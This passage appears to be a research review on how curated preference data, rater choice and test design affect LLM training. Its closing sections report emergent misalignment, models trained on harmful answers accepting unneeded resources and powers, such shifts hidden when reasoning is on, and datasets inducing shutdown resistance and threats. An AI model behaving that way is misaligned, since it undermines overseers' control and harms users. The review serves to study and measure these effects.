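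The smallest differences on the difficulty measure are negative, so the method begins with pairs where the scoring model gives a higher score to the answer that the annotator rejected. Some of those labels are presumably mistakes. When Qi and colleagues kept only the hardest 5% of the SHP pairs, the reward model scored 62.8, compared with 68.8 for a random 10%. Halving the data may account for some of the gap, but bad labels would also explain it.

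Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, did nearly the opposite. They scored both answers in every pair with a reward model and discarded pairs where the rejected answer scored higher, which made up 20–30% of pairs in four of the five open datasets they studied. They also filtered by prompt quality and adjusted the balance of tasks. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. All eight models they trained had a higher average score over 14 benchmarks with UltraMix than with TuluDPO. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 56.04 with UltraMix and 53.96 with TuluDPO.

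Djuhera and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random sample of the same size, or results from repeated seeds. They got the same result with eight models, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation. But they built UltraMix in three rounds, adding data after seeing where earlier versions did badly on the same benchmarks they used to evaluate it, which gives it an advantage on those benchmarks. Versions made with only the reward filter or only the quality filter did worse than TuluDPO. Without a random baseline, it isn't clear how much of the final gain came from choosing good pairs and how much from changing the mix of tasks.

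The strongest evidence for selection comes from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. For each of seven tests, they selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and trained Llama 2 7B on them. Their best method, RDS+, takes a few sample questions from the target test and selects training examples that produce similar internal states in the model. It averaged 50.5, compared with 40.7 for random samples and 41.1 for random samples balanced across sources. The researchers redrew the random samples and retrained three times but ran RDS+ only once, though a gap of more than 9 points over seven tests is unlikely to be luck. Three of the other five methods did worse than random selection.

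The gains were very uneven. RDS+ raised the AlpacaEval score from 15.1 to 53.5 and the score on grade-school mathematics from 17.4 to 33.9, but the MMLU score only from 46.9 to 47.5. Selection helps most when most of the pool is irrelevant to the goal. Here, two large collections, FLAN and Open Orca, dominated the pool, so a random sample probably contained few examples resembling chats or worked maths problems.

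RDS+ also had a large advantage because it selected data using sample questions from the tests. Ivison and colleagues tried replacing these with prompts from Arena Hard, a separate collection of difficult requests, while choosing one larger dataset for all seven tests. On the first pool, this version scored 50.4, compared with 50.9 for normal RDS+ and 47.5 for a balanced random sample. On a second pool, with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 67.3, compared with 74.7 for a balanced random sample. Selecting for a known target may be fair for a curated feedback set, because a developer who wants more polite replies can describe them in advance.

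### Machine selection and human curation

Almost all of this evidence comes from programs selecting from existing examples. The closest thing to a test of human choice is a comparison by Ivison and colleagues, using the open models Tülu 2 and Tülu 3. The models' developers had decided by hand how much data to take from each source, and the comparison set their mixtures against random samples of the same size from the same sources. Tülu 2's mixture scored 49.5, against 44.5 for ordinary random samples and 47.5 for balanced ones. Tülu 3's scored 73.3, against 74.6 and 74.7. The developers' mixtures therefore scored higher than the random samples for Tülu 2 and lower for Tülu 3, with a single run of each mixture. Deciding how much to take from each source is also very different from choosing examples by reading them one by one.

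People who build a curated feedback set often add answers or labels that weren't in any existing pool. The writer hired for PALMS wrote new answers, for example, and a careful annotator can correct a label that a hurried one got wrong. In most of these studies, the selected and random samples come from the same pool of answers and labels, so both benefit equally from any care that went into making it. A tie between them therefore doesn't show that the care was wasted.

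The failures are mostly evidence against the scores that the programs used, such as an answer's length, how predictable it is, or the rating GPT-3.5 gives it. Someone reading 500 replies to bereaved people might notice that a long, fluent one was glib and discard it. None of these experiments tested whether discarding such replies would improve the trained model.

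## Whether it matters whose judgments are used

Selecting examples from an existing pool does not change the judgments in it. To test whether it matters whose judgments are used, a researcher can have two groups rate the same answers to the same prompts, then train a model on each group's ratings, using the same settings and number of ratings and repeating the training with several seeds. Both datasets then have the same format and subject matter, so a consistent difference between the models has to come from the groups' judgments. PALMS did not include this control.

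A swap like this can also produce two nearly identical models, which is harder to interpret. The training may respond only to the format of the data, or the two groups may have agreed about most answers, so that the researcher trained twice on almost the same dataset. If two groups prefer the same answer in 90% of pairs, swapping them changes only one label in ten, and some of those labels would also change between two random samples from a single group. The result therefore depends on how much the groups differ and how much people disagree within each group.

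### Principles written by the public

The best-known early experiment on this question changed who wrote a set of rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 Americans how an AI chatbot should behave. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions left 275 statements.

The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement with it. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. This is a sensible way to write rules for a product that everyone shares, but it is a weak test of whether it matters whose judgments are used, because it discards the statements on which the two groups differed most.

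Huang and colleagues then trained a model on the public's principles using Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a language model judges answers against written principles and a developer trains on those judgments. The public's views therefore affected the trained model only through another model's judgments. They trained a second model on the principles Anthropic had written for its Claude models. Everything else was the same, including the pre-training, the human feedback on helpfulness, the number of training steps and the random seeds. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped.

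| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| "Harmfulness" or "harmlessness" (Elo) | 0.0 | 22.0 |

Elo is a rating system from chess that turns a gap in scores into an expected share of wins. For a gap of 22 points, the expected share for the higher-scoring model is:

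$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-22/400}} \approx 0.53$$

People comparing the two models would be expected to pick the higher-scoring one about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. It is also unclear which model did better, because the paper labels this score harmfulness in its table and harmlessness in its text, where it then concludes that people found the model with Anthropic's principles slightly more *helpful*.

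The clearest difference was in social bias. The model with the public's principles had lower bias in all nine categories of a test that measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle that answers should be accessible to people with disabilities.

The scores in all nine categories come from the same two models, so they aren't nine independent confirmations, and the gap between the models may hold only for the seeds they share. The two sets of principles also differ in more than who wrote them. More than half of the public's principles encourage something good ("Choose the response that is most friendly"), while Anthropic's tend more to discourage something bad, and that difference in phrasing could affect a model regardless of who wrote the principles.

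Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, and they offer examples instead. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's principles explained at length why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This difference matches the public's emphasis on objectivity, but the researchers wrote their prompts after reading both sets of principles and looking for places where the models might differ.

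In 2025 OpenAI also asked about a thousand people around the world to judge model answers, and used the disagreements to revise the Model Spec, its written guidelines for how its models should behave. A later OpenAI dataset, CoVal, adds the criteria people gave for their rankings, and OpenAI used those criteria to predict rankings. Neither of these uses tests how training on the data would affect a model's behaviour.

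### Ratings from different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained directly on people's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from a pool of 1,761 prompt-response pairs on gender-related topics, generated by a model without safety training.

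Ratings differed between groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

For each comparison, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and trained a separate model on each group's ratings with DPO. They repeated this with seven open models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters, then had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies. It scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged emotional awareness as simply present or absent. Averaged over the seven models, the differences were:

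- Women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than men's ratings did.
- Liberals' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than conservatives' did.
- White participants' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than Black participants' did.

All three differences were statistically significant and specific. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness. The datasets were small. Only 138 participants were Black and each rated five responses, so neither arm of that comparison can have had more than 690 ratings.

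This is probably the closest published experiment to the ideal swap, but the researchers report only one result per arm for each model, with no repeated seeds. Using seven models partly makes up for that. But all seven learned from the same ratings, so any accident in those ratings would affect them all. Each person rated five responses drawn at random from the pool, and 690 ratings can't cover even half of it, so the Black and White arms must have learned partly from different responses. If one arm happened to get more clear-cut cases, all seven models could show the effect.

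The researchers could address this with a simple control. They could split the women at random into two halves, train a model on each half's ratings, and measure how far apart the models end up when the two groups of raters don't differ demographically. Scores on a test of general knowledge, which was unrelated to the training, suggest that the difference might not be zero. The trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, ranged from 51.4% to 61.4% on that test, although all of them had learned only from ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness.

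It is also unclear what the models learned from each group. The survey found that some groups gave higher ratings on average, but DPO learns from which of two responses is better, and raising every rating by the same amount would not change that. For the models to differ, the groups must have ranked some responses differently, or the two samples must have differed in some other way.

Ali and colleagues describe their technical choices as having stronger effects than the choice of raters. Whether this holds for the rating scale depends on how the difference is measured. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model, and training on the same ratings converted to yes or no lowered it by 0.198. The first reduction is 22% larger, but the difference of 0.044 is about the same as the effect of swapping one group of raters for another. The yes-or-no version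 also left out every neutral rating, so it had less data.

### When raters disagree

The treatment of disagreement mattered more. On average, about three people rated each response, and they gave differing ratings in 85% of cases. A developer has to do something about this before training, and Ali and colleagues tried five options. They don't give the sizes of the resulting datasets, but the number of ratings allows an estimate:

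| What the researchers kept | Approximate number of labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| The most common rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One person's rating, picked at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 260 | 0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement between raters is informative, and that discarding it makes a model less safe. They emphasise the comparison between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote, but this is weak evidence because keeping every rating produced about three times as many labels. Averaging the ratings is a better comparison, because it produced as many labels as the majority vote and still reduced toxicity by a further 0.071.

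Part of the explanation may be that there were too few raters for a majority vote to work well. If two people disagree, or three people give three different ratings, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. In those cases, a majority vote is the same as picking one person at random, and the two methods scored almost the same.

The unanimous set did very badly, but this may be partly because it had roughly a seventh as many labels as the averaged set. It probably also contained mostly obvious cases, because those are the ones everybody agrees on. Training on a random sample of 260 averaged ratings would show how much of the loss came from size alone. This would be useful to know because developers who build curated feedback sets often require agreement between annotators as a sign of quality.

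### Opinions that pull in opposite directions

Women and men in that study agreed on a lot, which may be why swapping their judgments had a modest effect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 200 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans for which the most common answers among Democrats and among Republicans fell on opposite sides of the scale. They set half aside for testing and had a language model reword each of the other 100 questions 25 times, producing 2,500 training examples.

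The researchers then trained models on eleven versions of this dataset, keeping the questions the same and varying only the share of examples with the Democratic answer, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) and five training sequences. Each sequence began with SFT, and four of them continued with DPO, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or both. The main score is the number of the model's answers that match the Democratic majority's answer, divided by the number that match either party's majority answer.

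After SFT alone, Llama's score ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the share of Democratic answers. Small changes near the middle had large effects. Raising the share from 40% to 60% raised the score from 0.26 to 0.72.

Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with three seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was typically between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the training sequence. For Llama after SFT it was 0.042, so the difference between two single runs on identical data would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. Moving from 40% to 60% Democratic answers changed the score by 0.46, nearly eight times as much. The questions, format and dataset size were all fixed, so this change is hard to attribute to anything except the content of the answers.

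The models also exaggerated the mix, since training on 60% Democratic answers produced a score of 0.72. Some of this comes from recording only the option to which the model gives the highest probability. A model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would give one option a probability of 60% and so be recorded as choosing it every time. Scoring the full probabilities instead reduced the exaggeration, especially after SFT, but did not eliminate it. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

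Those results are for reworded versions of the training questions. On the hundred questions that the training did not cover, the models still leaned the way the data did, but less strongly. Llama's average distance from an even split was 18.8 points on these questions and 35.5 points on the reworded ones. In the comparison between college graduates and people with no education beyond high school, the figures were 9.2 and 37.3. The models had evidently learned something more general than a list of answers, though much of the effect was limited to questions close to the training ones.

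The labels may explain why Ali and colleagues found so much less, although the two studies use different scales and their numbers can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues labelled each question with a group's most common answer, and they note that the parties' full distributions of answers were similar on many questions. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans choose the first of two options, the majority labels are opposites. But a Democrat and a Republican picked at random would agree about 50% of the time, and so would two Democrats. Training data made from individual answers would therefore be almost the same for both parties.

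The studies suggest that a model can learn the content of a few thousand judgments very faithfully, and that real groups of people often don't differ much in their judgments. The party study measures how much the content can matter when two datasets contradict each other on every question. Replacing one panel of raters with another would probably have a far smaller effect, unless the panels disagree about most of what they rate.

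The effect also depends on what the model learned earlier. The researchers took versions of Llama that already leaned towards one party and trained them again on each of the eleven mixes. After a second round of SFT, a mix between 40% and 60% brought any of them back to an even split. After DPO, a balanced mix left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. This may be because balanced preference pairs push a model equally hard in both directions, which has little effect on a strong existing lean. A few thousand balanced preferences might therefore leave an existing bias almost unchanged. When the sequence included GRPO, no mix restored balance for some starting points.

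A model can also pick up opinions from training data that doesn't express any. In another experiment, smaller models learned to copy partisan versions of Llama on tasks such as grade-school mathematics and general knowledge. The teachers differed from each other by an average of 62.8 points on the covered questions. Their students differed by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model, and always in the same direction as the teachers. The effects are small, but they complicate any comparison in which a language model wrote part of the training data, because some of the judgments in that data may be the model's.

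### A person's own feedback

Groups are a crude way to divide people, and two liberals can want very different things from a chatbot. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own feedback. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had given about 68,000 ratings of replies from 21 language models, which comes to roughly 46 ratings each. Two years later, 530 of these people returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which:

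- The *base* model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for conversation.
- The *pooled* model was the same model after DPO on everyone's ratings together.
- The *personalised* model learned from the same ratings, but it also learned a short code for each person, equivalent to ten extra tokens in front of the prompt, which adjusted its replies to that person.
- The *prompted* model had no extra training. It received a written description of the person, either their demographics alone or a summary that also drew on their earlier feedback.

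Participants wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and picked the best. After longer conversations, they rated each model from 0 to 100.

| Model | Picked as best first reply | Rating compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Participants liked both fine-tuned models better than the base model, but most of the benefit came from training on ratings, regardless of whose they were. The personalised model led the pooled model by 1.46 points, about a quarter of its lead over the base model. When participants ranked the four models instead of rating them, the difference between the personalised and pooled models was not statistically significant.

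Even that small lead may not come from the personal feedback, because the two models also differ in training method and each comes from a single training run. The most direct test would be to give people a model with a stranger's code and see whether they liked it less, but none of the four arms included this test.

Raters' shared preferences also explain part of the result. The fine-tuned models' first replies were 71 characters longer on average, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Controlling for length considerably reduced the pooled model's advantage over the base model, but the personalised model's advantage remained significant. An LLM judge also found the fine-tuned models more specific, more sycophantic (quicker to flatter and agree) and more inclined to act like a friend. People tended to favour all three traits, even after controlling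 for length. If most raters like long, specific and agreeable replies, training on ratings from a different thousand people would probably have much the same effect on a model.

Kirk and colleagues warn that the effect might be larger with more feedback per person. They also suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised, because people who ask similar questions tend to want similar answers. Someone who returned to the subjects they raised in 2023 would have benefited from their own old ratings and those of people like them, without any personal code.

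### Simulated raters

Recruiting 530 people is expensive, and many researchers use a language model to simulate each user. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, giving it each participant's demographics and written statements about their values and what they wanted from an AI. GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

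Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models nearly the same way as real people, although the version that read the real conversations swapped the top two. They were much worse at predicting individuals' favourites. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite model 40.1% of the time after reading that person's conversations, and 32.3% of the time after having conversations of its own. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

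Position also strongly influenced GPT-4o's rankings. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in 7.2%. For human participants, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. The simulated users were also far more alike than the real ones. They tended to discuss topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the humans brought up abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

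A simulation like this might be good enough for choosing between two versions of a product. It is a poor way to find out whether it matters whose judgments go into a dataset, because it loses most of the variation between people, although it gets the average roughly right. A developer who trained models on ratings from a simulated liberal and a simulated conservative would learn mostly about the simulator. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer methods train simulators specifically to behave like people.

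### Judgments that change

People also disagree with themselves. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated and ranked the same four conversations within minutes, yet they ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time.

Longer gaps have a similar effect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a study in which more than 400 people chose between hypothetical patients for a kidney transplant over three to five sessions. On average, they gave a different answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time. Simple models trained to predict people's choices were less accurate for those whose answers changed more, and the models also became less accurate over time. Some of the changed answers may be lapses of attention and others real changes of mind, which are hard to tell apart from the answers alone.

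Any comparison between groups has to account for how often people change their own answers. Suppose the same people label the data again a month later and reverse 15% of their choices. If replacing them with another group changes 20% of the labels, asking the first group again could have produced most of that change. Ali and colleagues' participants rated each response only once, so their data can't show how much of the 85% disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

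People's general preferences about how a model should behave seem more stable than their ratings of individual responses. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of a good AI model that they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. This might be a reason to collect written principles instead of ratings, although approving one's own old statement is much easier than giving the same rating twice, and 46.8% of participants edited their text when given the chance.

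## Whether the tests can detect the change

Several experiments so far have found little difference between models trained on different data. The datasets may have had similar effects, but a weak test would give the same result. A test can miss a change because it has too few questions, because its scores depend on something other than the behaviour of interest, or because none of its questions cover the behaviour that changed.

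### How small a change a test can detect

Solaiman and Dennison tested the PALMS models on 40 questions, five for each of eight topics, and collected three answers to each question. In a pass/fail test of the same size, each model would give 120 answers. If about half of them passed, the pass rate would have a standard error of √(0.25/120), or about 4.6 percentage points. The difference in pass rate between two independent samples of that size would have a standard error of about 6.5 points.

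Researchers usually want 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. To meet that standard, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 18 points. If a dataset raised the pass rate from 50% to 60%, the developer would have about a one-in-three chance of getting a significant result.

Even 18 points is optimistic, because three answers to the same question tend to pass or fail together. If they correlate at 0.5, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is about 26 points. For a single topic, with five questions and 15 answers, it is over 70 points. (PALMS raters scored answers from 1 to 5, which carries more information than pass or fail, so these figures don't apply to PALMS itself. But its ratings for each topic also rest on 15 answers per model.)

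Asking both models the same questions narrows the gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference δ that such a test can detect. With 80% power and the same number of answers from each model, it is:

$$\delta \approx 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of answers each model gives per question. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary. ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question, and is small if the same questions are hard for both models.

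If the two models' pass rates on individual questions correlate at 0.8, which is plausible for two versions of one model, the detectable gap in the 40-question test falls from 26 points to 16. Collecting ten answers per question lowers it to 12, but even unlimited answers to the same 40 questions would leave it at about 10. Detecting a 4-point gain, like the one from curation in the invented politeness example, would take about 650 questions with three answers each. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. These figures don't account for the variation between training runs, which more questions can't reduce.

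Miller also advises against setting the temperature to zero just to make a test more precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, and collecting more answers to each question can't reduce that variance.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports detection limits measured on real models. One test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would decline money, access or powers that its task did not require. As a check, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The two sets typically differed by about 3 points.

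The smallest shift the test could detect depended on how well the model already behaved. It was about 3 points when Qwen3.5-9B declined about 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models that declined about 85% or 63% of the time. On a separate test of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. The 3-point limit is more useful for detecting damage than improvement, because a model that already declines 95% of the time can improve by only 5 points.

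### Signal and noise

A longer test is not always better. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose judging a benchmark by how far apart it places different models compared with how much one model's score fluctuates:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|\,/\,\bar{m}}{\text{SD}(c_1,\dots,c_n)\,/\,\bar{c}}$$

The signal, in the numerator, is the largest gap between any two models' final scores *m*, divided by the average score. The noise, in the denominator, is the standard deviation of the scores *c* from the last *n* checkpoints of a single training run, divided by the average of those scores. On ARC Challenge, a science test, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters ranged over 1.7 points, although the model had almost finished training.

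The researchers checked whether this ratio identifies useful benchmarks. They took models pre-trained on 25 different bodies of text, ranked the small models on each benchmark, and counted how often pairs of datasets kept the same order with larger models. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with this agreement, while signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with it. A benchmark is not much use unless the differences between models' scores are large compared with how much each score fluctuates.

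Some of their ways to raise the ratio take little extra work. Sixteen of the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had a higher ratio than the full test and agreed better with the larger models' ranking. Averaging the last few checkpoints also helped. The largest improvements came from measuring the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead of checking whether it produced that answer. On MBPP, a programming test, this raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8. The probability a model assigns to the right program can rise long before it can write one that works.

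A benchmark with an excellent signal-to-noise ratio for pre-training could be useless for comparing models trained on small curated feedback sets. The signal in these experiments came from models pre-trained on entirely different text, and two sets of 500 judgments will rarely produce models that differ as much. A developer would do better to measure the spread in scores between models trained on different small datasets and divide it by the variation between seeds. Heineman and colleagues found that fluctuation between checkpoints was a good substitute for variation between seeds, but they tested this only in pre-training, which involves far more updates than a few passes through 500 examples.

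### Judges that reward style

More questions reduce random error but do nothing about a grader that consistently rewards the wrong thing. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five LLM judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and bullet points. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other:

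| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for every model judge except GPT-4o. The model judges' preference would be reasonable if people found formatted text easier to read. The human choices are only weak evidence against that, because the sample is tiny. Newer judges may behave differently, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that strong judges remain susceptible to several of the 12 biases it covers.

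Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter less when comparing a model before and after training, because they affect both scores equally and cancel out. They don't cancel out if training changes a feature the judge favours, such as formatting. In that case, the fair comparison is with a control arm trained on equally well-formatted answers.

Better judging methods also help. Soumik had judges score each answer on five criteria, explain their reasoning and compare every pair in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points. The best combination of judge and method still agreed with people only 71% of the time.

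### One dataset, two verdicts

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two datasets. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) trained the open models MPT-7B and MPT-30B on the 1,000 examples from LIMA and, separately, on one of two collections called Instruct (59,300 examples for MPT-7B and 56,200 for MPT-30B). GPT-4 judged the models' answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts, and 34 standard benchmarks measured their knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

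GPT-4 preferred the larger LIMA model to the one trained on the full Instruct collection 60.7% of the time, but the Instruct model did better on the benchmarks, especially at reading comprehension. Whether 1,000 good examples appear to beat 56,200 ordinary ones therefore depends on which test is used.

The researchers also trained MPT-30B on 1,000 random examples from Instruct. That model matched the one trained on the full collection on the benchmarks, but GPT-4 preferred the LIMA model to it 79.5% of the time. Both datasets had 1,000 examples, so size can't explain the gap. Each model did well on the test that resembled its training data. LIMA consists mostly of open questions with long answers, while many Instruct examples have short, factual answers like those in the benchmarks.

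The choice of prompts can't fully explain why GPT-4 favoured the LIMA models, because it favoured them even on prompts from the Instruct test set. GPT-4's preference may also reflect style. The LIMA models tended to write longer answers with bullet points, and Jha and colleagues did not check how much length contributed. They collected three answers to every prompt but trained each model only once.

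Mixing the datasets gave the best results for the smaller model. After training on LIMA and 5,000 random Instruct examples, it scored about as well on the benchmarks as the model trained on all of Instruct, and GPT-4 chose its responses over the LIMA model's 65.1% of the time.

### What a reward model's accuracy predicts

A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a language model trained with it, but it can be useful for other purposes.

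*RewardBench 2* reports tests of 113 reward models on *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers to a prompt (16 here) and the reward model picks one. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers can therefore rely fairly safely on benchmark accuracy.

The same researchers used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where differences in their accuracy mattered much less. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and training with the reasonably accurate reward models raised this to about 60.3, the score of a version trained with DPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model or when its training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning.

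Accuracy probably predicts best-of-N results better than reinforcement learning results because best-of-N closely resembles the benchmark. In both, a reward model picks from several finished answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model keeps changing in response to the scores, so it can begin to write answers unlike any in the benchmark. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly reports that more accurate reward models led to better results overall, but that equally accurate ones could lead to quite different results.

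### Checks that need no judge

A program can grade some behaviours. One category of questions in *RewardBench 2* adds instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short script can check. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built 48,000 prompts from combinations of 23 constraints that a program can verify, and used the prompts to compare different kinds of preference pairs.

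Pairs with a large difference in quality generally worked better than pairs with a small one, though a mixture was often best. Training on moderately difficult prompts carried over to other tasks better than training on easier or harder ones. A program checked the constraints, so a judge's preference for bullet points could not have influenced those scores.

However, a program can check only what someone can define exactly. It can count words or detect Greek, but it can't determine whether a reply to a bereaved person is kind. It can also pass useless answers. The models that stopped answering while their win rates rose would have done very well on a test of avoiding the letter *u*. For a behaviour like politeness, a developer could track exact measures such as answer length and the share of empty replies to see whether a higher score from the judge comes with some unwanted change.

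### Changes nobody tested for

Even a perfect test of politeness would not show that training had also made a model dishonest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that Anthropic found only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset about business skills had made the model more dishonest.

The best-known case of this kind is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. Kaplan notes that the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. Since the format and code were the same, the models must have been responding to the context. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and others, reports that a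 model trained on outdated bird names began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century.

Such effects can be too rare for a small test to catch. Kaplan cites an experiment in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it. At the higher rate, a test with 120 answers would have about a 44% chance of containing no misaligned answers. Reliably detecting the difference would take roughly 1,600 answers from each model.

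Other off-target effects are large but appear only under certain conditions. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between 0% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so the version trained only on correct answers is a good control arm. The table shows how much less often each model declined resources and powers it did not need, compared with that control:

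| Share of harmful answers | Change with reasoning on, in points | Change with reasoning off, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Training data with 75% harmful answers looked harmless when the model was tested only with reasoning on, so that it worked through a problem in writing before it answered. A second training run with another seed also showed little change in this mode (−2.3 points), but the same model had shifted by 30 points with reasoning off. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide part of the shift, so the content of the reasoning can't be the only cause.

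Averaging many behaviours into one score can hide a change too. In Kaplan's preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move, even though self-interested behaviour had clearly increased. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues for measuring behaviours separately, citing earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations. Its benchmark covers eight behaviours and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

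Testing more behaviours also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant change even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Kaplan dealt with this by using the preliminary run only to choose which behaviours to study, then writing new questions about them. The measured effect on self-interest shrank from about 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick an effect because it looked large.

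### Side effects by the thousand

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, each built by hand or found by accident. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues released 6,575 of them, each with about 150 prompts and answers. The side effects covered eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and speaking as if from the 19th century.

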